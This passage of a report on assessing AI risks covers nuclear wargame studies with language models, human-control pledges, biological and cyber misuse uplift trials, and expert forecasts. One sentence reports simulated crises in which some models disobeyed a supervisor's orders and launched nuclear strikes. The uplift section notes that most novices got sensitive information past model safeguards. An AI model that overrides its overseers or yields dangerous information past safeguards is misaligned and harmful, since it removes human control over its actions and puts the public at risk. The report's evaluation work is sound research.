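The effects of wording and scoring are easier to check, because researchers can change one thing at a time. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose significantly in three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. Payne acknowledges that his deadlines came with different stories and stakes, so we can't tell from his games how much the deadline itself mattered. A better experiment would run every scenario with and without a deadline,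 let accidents reduce escalation as well as increase it, and include a rule under which both sides do better if they settle. It would also count nuclear threats separately from nuclear use.

In most of these experiments the model decides alone, whereas a real president would hear from generals, diplomats and intelligence officers. The model would more likely have written a summary that one of these advisers read before the meeting. To measure its influence, researchers could randomly assign experienced officials to teams, give only half of the teams the model's advice, and see whether those teams escalate more. Wargames give people a strong bias towards action, according to an article in War on the Rocks, so the human teams would be an imperfect standard. But both halves would share that bias, so the difference between them would still be informative.

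The number of runs limits what a study can show about rare events. If a model gets through 10 runs without a nuclear attack, its true rate of attack could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of 10 clean runs (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean runs, the upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. In Payne's 21 games, a model deliberately chose all-out war once, which is compatible with rates from about 0.1 to 24 per cent, even if one treats the games as comparable. However, more runs do not help if the scenarios are unrealistic. All 380,560 answers in Jensen and colleagues' data are based on scenarios by two writers.

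Results also go out of date quickly. Rivera and colleagues found large differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models from one company, and companies have since replaced the models that Payne tested. A ministry should test the exact version it intends to use, with its own instructions and documents, and repeat the test after every update. These tests would measure how often the model gives bad advice under set conditions, but assessors would still have to rely on expert forecasts for the probability of nuclear war.

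### What nuclear states have said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" arguably includes early warning and analysis. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This leaves each side free to let software prepare that decision. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, but did not define control or provide for inspections.

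The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 left a less clear record. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. An assessor should therefore cite the agreement as Bessent's account, not as an extension of the Lima statement. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a recommendation without reading it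 is still involved in the decision.

UN votes are just as easy to misread. The United States, Russia, Britain and France are on Jensen and colleagues' list, but all four voted against the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command. A government can support a principle and still reject a particular text or the forum that adopts it, so the vote does not show that any of the four wants to let a machine launch missiles.

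A public promise to leave the launch decision to humans is still useful. It suggests that a government expects political damage if people find out it has handed that decision to software, and legislators and allies can quote it. But the promise does not show that the government keeps AI out of early warning, or that the person in charge would have enough time and information to disagree with the software. It also depends on the software obeying orders. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models played through simulated crises, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

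Other countries also cannot easily check whether a government keeps its promise. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent test. Inspectors have no instrument that can detect whether an officer or a language model wrote the assessment a president receives. A parliamentary committee with security clearance can at least ask its own government which software contributes to a nuclear warning, whether a different kind of sensor has to confirm the warning, and how many minutes the head of state would then have to decide.

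## Assessing misuse for biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Assessors of misuse can draw on experiments with real people, whereas researchers cannot stage a nuclear crisis to study it. For example, researchers can give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task. These experiments cover only some of the steps between intending an attack and injuring someone, so assessors have to use their judgment about the rest.

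### From intention to harm

The assessor first identifies the actor, who might be a teenager, a criminal gang or a trained biologist. The assessor then works out what the actor lacks (knowledge, practical skill, materials, money or time), how much of that AI supplies, which barriers remain, and how many people a successful attack would harm. State weapons programmes are mostly missing from this literature because the main panels exclude military uses.

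A report that establishes only that a chatbot can write malicious code has assessed one step of an attack. Suppose a gang wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, and uses a chatbot to write the code because none of its members can program. The gang still has to get into the network and collect the money without being caught, and the hospital may have backups that let it refuse to pay. If everything works, the hospital cancels operations for a week.

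How much that link matters depends on the others. Suppose an attempt at some attack requires knowledge, laboratory work and a number of further steps, and that would-be attackers manage these 80, 2 and 10 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is

0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625.

AI that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise this to 1 in 500. AI that only doubled the success rate in the laboratory would raise it to about 1 in 310. These numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over biological misuse is about which case is closer to reality.

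AI could also increase the number of attempts, for example by making a plan look feasible to someone who would otherwise have given up. If ten people try instead of one, the risk rises about tenfold even if none of them is more skilled. Uplift trials cannot measure this effect, because researchers recruit the volunteers and tell them what to attempt.

### What the panels concluded about biology and chemistry

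Companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, but Bengio and colleagues do find that AI systems can explain and troubleshoot procedures and put scattered information into context faster than a novice could with a search engine. They do not say how much this adds to the danger. Some experts they cite argue that most beginners would still be unable to get the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the complex procedures.

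The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar position in July 2026. According to its preliminary report, studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the extent of the risk and the conditions under which someone could deliberately cause a pandemic remain poorly understood. The panel lists the subject among its evidence gaps. The report therefore supports the claim that knowledge has become easier to get, but not that attacks have become more likely.

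Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that chemistry gets less attention than biology, and most of the controlled trials concern biology. Readers who see the two joined in a chapter title can get the impression that the evidence covers both equally.

The law also limits what researchers can test. A realistic test of whether AI helps people make a weapon might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing the result could help an attacker. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria, but this requires a judgment about how similar the skills are.

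### Question tests

The easiest evidence to collect comes from tests in which a model answers questions, and scores on these have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets longer tasks that combine biology with programming and require the model to use software tools. The leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks too, but the number of experts who took the test limits how precisely anyone can rank a model among them.

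Such scores may overstate the help a beginner gets. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions in technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete.

Scores can also understate the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single answer does not show what somebody could achieve by talking to several models for hours and checking their answers against each other. Assessors can use a question test to find out what a model knows and to decide which models to put through a more expensive trial.

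### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who have access to AI with people who do not, so that the assessor does not credit AI with information the volunteers could have found through a search engine.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest and longest such trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier trials had at most ten participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

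This result does not show that AI gives no help. There were only nine successes in all, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

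The AI group did slightly better on the more detailed measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

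Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in tasks on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. That ratio doesn't show how accurate either group was, because a rise from 5 to 21 per cent would produce about the same ratio as a rise from 20 to 83 per cent. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot can replace a virologist.

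The models alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An assessor who counts a safeguard as a remaining barrier should therefore test it with ordinary users as well as specialists.

The trial with the most participants assessed written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report on 527 non-experts, although their group sizes add up to 531. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, compared an unreleased model with internet search in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. When they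 repeated the test with added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limit.

Under their strict rule, uplift was "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who wrote a plan from scratch and for people who improved an existing one. In chemistry, AI improved some non-scientific parts of existing plans, which did not meet this standard. A strict rule prevents false alarms but can miss a real effect, so a summary should not report "no confirmed uplift" as "no uplift".

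The same trial shows how far a model's ability can differ from the uplift it gives users. Experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the AI's instructions as equal to those of an expert teacher, depending on the field. By that measure alone, the model would have exceeded the limit in all four fields.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning exercise in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to judge whether releasing it increases the risk, but it doesn't measure how much AI as a whole has added to what people could do with a search engine.

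Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model is 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the last, ten developers in a row can truthfully report a small added risk. Yet the tenth model is about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A regulator should ask for comparisons with both the previous model and the starting point.

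| Trial | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans | Internet only | Material uplift confirmed for radiological plans only |
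| Reflection | A small number of novices, written plans | Another AI model | Not statistically significant |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the 153-participant and 57-participant trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, but the two trials also differed in their participants, scoring and time limits. The Amazon trial is a further reason for caution, because it found no material uplift in biology even though its participants did no laboratory work either. One possible reason is that a novice can use AI to look up the answer to a well-defined question, but a long plan also requires the judgement to notice what is missing.

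### Developers' risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of ability at which a company has promised to add safeguards or hold back a model. Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies applied their thresholds in 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

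A company may activate bioweapon safeguards because it cannot prove they are unnecessary, so a headline about the decision is easily misread as news that the model was found to be dangerous. Suppose a company tests a model with 20 volunteers and sees no effect on their success rate. Such a small trial would probably miss a doubling of that rate, so a cautious company would add the safeguards anyway. If it then tested 2,000 people and still saw no effect, it might reasonably remove the safeguards, although the model had not changed.

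Thresholds are weak evidence of how large a risk is, but better evidence of how a company behaves when it doesn't know the size of the risk. A policy that requires safeguards until tests rule out the danger gives a company a reason to pay for better tests, if it keeps to the policy under commercial pressure.

Outsiders can seldom check developers' risk assessments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers set their own thresholds, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of published model reports, none of which met all of the review's reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. Two companies could therefore use the same word for different levels of danger, and a reader would have no way to tell.

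Safeguards also work best while the company runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people can remove the safeguards. For an open-weight model, an assessor should therefore use results from tests without safeguards, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which volunteers used models without the normal filters.

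### Are skill and materials the real obstacle?

Sceptics argue that a lack of knowledge was never what stopped people from making biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to spread biological agents failed. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, after years of work by a large team. On this view, a chatbot that explains what is already in textbooks removes only a minor obstacle.

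The low success rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues support the sceptics' argument about skill. About 95 per cent of the volunteers in each group failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. But the trial did not test whether people could obtain materials, because the researchers had already bought everything. A real attacker would have to find equipment and supplies without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

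In the same trial, the researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Sceptics therefore have reason to be cautious, because tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier in some tasks than specialists believe.

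A more important reply is that the people to worry about may be trained scientists rather than beginners. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Someone like that already has skill and access to materials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that AI will help specialists work faster, take on a wider range of work and troubleshoot, and will help people in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes such people more efficient or enables complete novices.

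GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, can increasingly do biological design work on their own. This gives more people access to specialised design tools and lets experts test far more designs. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Someone must still turn a design into a working organism, and many AI-generated designs fail when tested. Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the skill needed, but for now people do most of the physical work.

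Users may also learn to get more out of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that novices could make better use of them. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

The sceptics have the stronger case when it comes to complete beginners using mid-2025 models. There is much less evidence about people with some training, and companies have since released far more capable models. A government that can afford one new trial should therefore recruit people with a year or two of laboratory experience and give them current models. Whichever side is right, it can meanwhile make the necessary materials harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

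### Cyberattacks in tests and in the world

Cyberattackers need no laboratory, so better software can lead to harm more quickly than in biology. Cyber assessors can also count incidents, but it is hard to tell what AI contributed to them.

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known weakness in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in about a year the success rate rose from 22.6 per cent to 66.6 per cent with one generation of models, and to 83.1 per cent with the next. The panel also describes a model that found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

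The panel's figures on the Firefox web browser come from practical use. Security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after the developers began using advanced models. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, but by its own figures the increase was between 1,300 and 2,000 per cent. Defenders made these fixes, and each one closed a hole that an attacker might have used, so an assessor would be wrong to count them as harms rather than benefits.

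In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods in real attacks rather than created new ones. The threat reports they reviewed describe uses such as stealing login details and automated scanning for weak points.

Nobody knows how much AI has changed the number of attacks. Developers' reports will miss some attacks because attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see what they do.

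Test results and real attacks differ partly because the two kinds of evidence concern different models. The 83.1 per cent on CyberGym came from preview models released only to selected organisations. The attack trends that Bengio and colleagues reviewed are from 2024 and 2025, before that limited release. Defenders can use a restricted model's high score to anticipate what may become widely available later, if open models catch up or somebody steals the restricted one.

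The tasks also differ from real attacks, in which reproducing a known weakness is only one step. An attacker then has to get past other defences, find something valuable and profit from it. Most attackers don't need an undiscovered flaw, because many organisations leave old ones unrepaired for months. A model that tries a known attack on 10,000 companies overnight is more useful to them than one that finds a new flaw.

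Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may have seen the answers during training, which inflates its score, or the testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which outsiders added supporting software to a model and reportedly found greater cyber abilities than pre-release tests had shown.

Incident counts have a different weakness, because they include only the attacks that someone detects. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and companies detect 400 of them. The next year there are again 1,000 attacks, but companies detect 600 because their monitoring has improved, perhaps with the help of AI. Reported attacks have risen by 50 per cent although the risk has not changed. A real increase could also be missing from the counts if AI helped attackers to hide.

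An assessor should record ability and harm separately, each with its own date and source, because a single "cyber risk score" would hide cases where one rises and the other does not. The ability record should include the test, the model and who can get access to it. The harm record should include the number of attacks, the losses, how many attacks got through, and how long attackers took to exploit a weakness after its publication. If ability rises and harm does not, defences may be working or attackers may not have caught up yet. If harm rises and ability does not, cheaper access is a likely cause.

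The evidence that AI helps individual attackers is nevertheless stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to the overall rise in data theft and ransomware appears limited, but that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it. Even an attack that uses only old methods can close a hospital, and a large increase in such attacks could do more damage than a few ingenious ones.

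Broad categories can blur these differences. The World Internet Conference counts misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns and says that such risks have already caused considerable harm. Its category includes fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge, and the cases it describes include criminals who cloned officials' voices. The statement is therefore not evidence that biological misuse has caused harm.

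### Armed groups and autonomous drones

Several bodies expect armed groups to obtain weapons that choose their own targets. In a 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC predicts that autonomous weapons will spread like any other weapon, and that armed groups and criminal organisations will be among those who use them unlawfully. According to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office said that autonomous capabilities are becoming cheaper, more accessible and easier to add to existing weapons. Anews reports that the UN human rights office gave a similar warning, but limited it to the case where states do not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

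In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to adopt a resolution that listed the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors among other concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows that many governments find this danger credible enough to mention, but it is not evidence that any armed group has such a weapon.

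Armed groups already have drones. Islamic State, for example, dropped small bombs from modified commercial drones during the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. People piloted those drones, so the uplift from autonomy is what it would add to attacks such a group can already carry out. A drone that recognises targets by itself could keep working when a defender jams its radio link, and one person might launch many at once. The group would still need explosives and a place to launch from.

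An army that respects humanitarian law has to show that its weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is difficult and expensive. This requirement may hardly matter to a group that wants to frighten a city, because the group can use software that fails the test. Critics cite the poor reliability of autonomous targeting as a reason for armies to wait, but it is not much protection against people who don't care whom they hit.

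A treaty between states banning these weapons should leave fewer in state arsenals for armed groups to buy or capture. It would have less effect on groups that make their own by adding image-recognition software to commercial drones, and controls on sales might matter more in those cases. An assessor could learn which is more common by examining captured drones and recording who made the parts, what software they contained, and whether a person had still picked the target.

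## Asking experts for probabilities

Laboratory trials, incident counts and simulated crises don't show how likely a disaster is, so experts have to estimate it. They are worth asking only when there is no record to count from and a decision depends on whether the chance is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Their estimates should be numerical, because readers attach very different percentages to words such as "unlikely".

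### Methods and steps

A survey asks many people the same questions once. It is cheap, but participants don't have to explain their answers or hear anyone else's. The Delphi method repeats the questions over several anonymous rounds, and between rounds participants see how the others answered and why. Anonymity makes it easier for a captain to disagree with a general. A forecasting tournament includes questions whose answers will soon be known, so the organisers can score everyone's accuracy. People who do well over many such questions are known as superforecasters.

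Performance weighting, a method associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, adds test questions to which the organisers already know the answers. Experts answer each with a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure. An expert whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about nine times in ten gets more weight than one whose ranges usually miss. Test questions that resemble the real one are hard to find, and a virologist who can estimate last year's flu deaths to within a thousand may still be poor at judging what terrorists will do.

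Suppose a defence ministry wants to know how likely autonomous weapons are to kill civilians. It could proceed as follows.

1. *Write a question that events can settle.* "Will autonomous weapons cause serious harm soon?" leaves too much open. A better version is "Will a UN body or a national court find, by 31 December 2030, that a weapon which chose its own target killed at least ten civilians in one attack?"
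2. *Choose the panel.* It should include engineers, officers, lawyers and people who investigate strikes, along with a few superforecasters who have no stake in the subject. The ministry should record who declined.
3. *Ask.* Each person answers alone and gives a range as well as a best guess.
4. *Share the reasons, without names.* An investigator might point out that courts hardly ever see a weapon's logs.
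5. *Ask again.* Some people will change their answers, and nobody should press the others to.
6. *Combine the answers*, with a formula chosen in advance.
7. *Report the spread*, and how many people answered each question.

The better question has a drawback, because its answer depends on whether somebody investigates and publishes as well as on whether the attack happens. The ministry could therefore also ask about the attack itself, even though nobody may ever be able to settle that second question. A large gap between the two answers would show that the panel expects most cases to stay hidden.

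Some terms are so disputed that organisers settle them by vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The question gave panel members a detailed definition and asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists.

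### Epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent for 2028, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

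Most participants thought AI would not pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 passed it within months of the survey. Anyone who still quotes 0.3 per cent as these experts' view is therefore quoting a forecast based on an assumption that soon proved false. The median forecast rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

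In a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues could compare forecasts with a real result, which the first study lacked. They asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists did worst, with 30 and 40 per cent, although the groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant.

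The same 77 people gave a median of 0.3 per cent for an outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that leads to 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down.

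The virology test is a reason to raise the estimate, but the laboratory trial is a reason to lower it. Researchers have not yet asked a panel to consider both results along with the models of late 2026.

### Nuclear war and the tournament of 2022

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters. To compare this with the epidemic forecasts, an assessor has to convert it to a yearly figure. If the risk is the same every year for 21 years, 5 per cent in total corresponds to

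1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24 per cent a year.

That is close to the 0.3 per cent probability for an epidemic, but the nuclear event would kill at least 10 million people, while the epidemic might kill only 100,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, of which the institute could score 38 by September 2025. The results, reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, weaken the case for relying on superforecasters to settle questions about AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability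 of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts.

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters also did best in predicting the laboratory trial, where AI helped less than people expected. A tendency to expect little change could explain both results, because superforecasters would then do well on questions where little happens and badly where a technology moves fast. The tournament gives some support to this explanation, since simple rules that assumed no change, or that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters.

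Accuracy on these short-term questions was also unrelated to what people thought about catastrophes by 2100, so an assessor can't use the scores to decide whose long-term estimates to believe. A better test may take decades. For *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts in 2022 and 2023 from a project that began in 1988.

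### The current panel on AI

The institute now also surveys a fixed group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was designed to track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public, and began with 339 experts. Because the same people answer each time, a change in the results means that people have changed their minds, which separate surveys can't show.

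The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's forecasts for catastrophes caused by AI that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel made these forecasts in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

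| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold difference. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30 per cent. Experts disagreed about how to separate the causes. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any catastrophe, including a nuclear war or a pandemic, while others treated those as separate risks.

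The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters need a rule for deciding when AI has caused the harm. For example, they must know whether to count a strike that kills 50 people if software proposed it and an officer approved it.

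### Surveys and a Delphi study

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in October 2025. Its 2,778 participants answered in late 2023, before most of the models that people now use existed. Seventy-three per cent thought there was reason for substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The participants gave no probability for such an attack or for a war.

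Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American security practitioners between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the US government. While 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, most gave a lower probability. Half of the 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons were concerned about integrating AI into nuclear command, and 21 per cent viewed it positively. The dangers they most often ranked in their top three were mistaken AI recommendations and automation bias under time pressure.

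The most relevant Delphi study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

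The category includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so it would be wrong to report this as a one-in-five chance that AI weapons kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion while testing the scale because estimates of current damage already exceeded that amount.

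| Study | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic in 2028, over 100,000 deaths | Median 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes a virology test |
| Williams, Karger and colleagues | 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million by 2045 | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI expert panel | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity by 2050 | Median 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) |
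| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 practitioners | AI causes over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 26% of them said 10% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, not all on every risk | AI weapons and cyberattacks, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion, by 2030 | Mean 21% |

Some of the same people worked on several of these studies, so the studies are less separate than they look. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute worked on the epidemic study, the nuclear study, the forecasts of the laboratory trial and the survey of practitioners. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led that survey, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's authors were also participants in it.

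### Autonomous weapons

No good elicitation on autonomous weapons exists. The closest studies either rank them among other concerns or group them with other military AI. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, lethal systems that act without human authorisation came second among concerns about military AI, behind decisions that move too fast for human command. A ranking does not show whether respondents thought the chance of harm was 1 or 50 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a likely source of the 50-death event, after infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. That category of military systems includes target-suggestion software as well as weapons.

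Older work has the same limits. In *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, 30 experts forecast how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, then scored their possible impact. These scores are not probabilities either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* describes a project in which professional forecasters judged whether measures to build confidence between nuclear powers would succeed.

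A ministry that wants probabilities for the risks of autonomous weapons will have to commission them. It should ask separately about attacks on the wrong target, the spread of the weapons to armed groups and unintended clashes between states, because a lawyer, a customs officer and an admiral would each know something about only one of these risks.

### How to combine five answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 per cent. The mean is

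(0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 5 + 20) / 5 = 26.6 / 5 ≈ 5.3 per cent.

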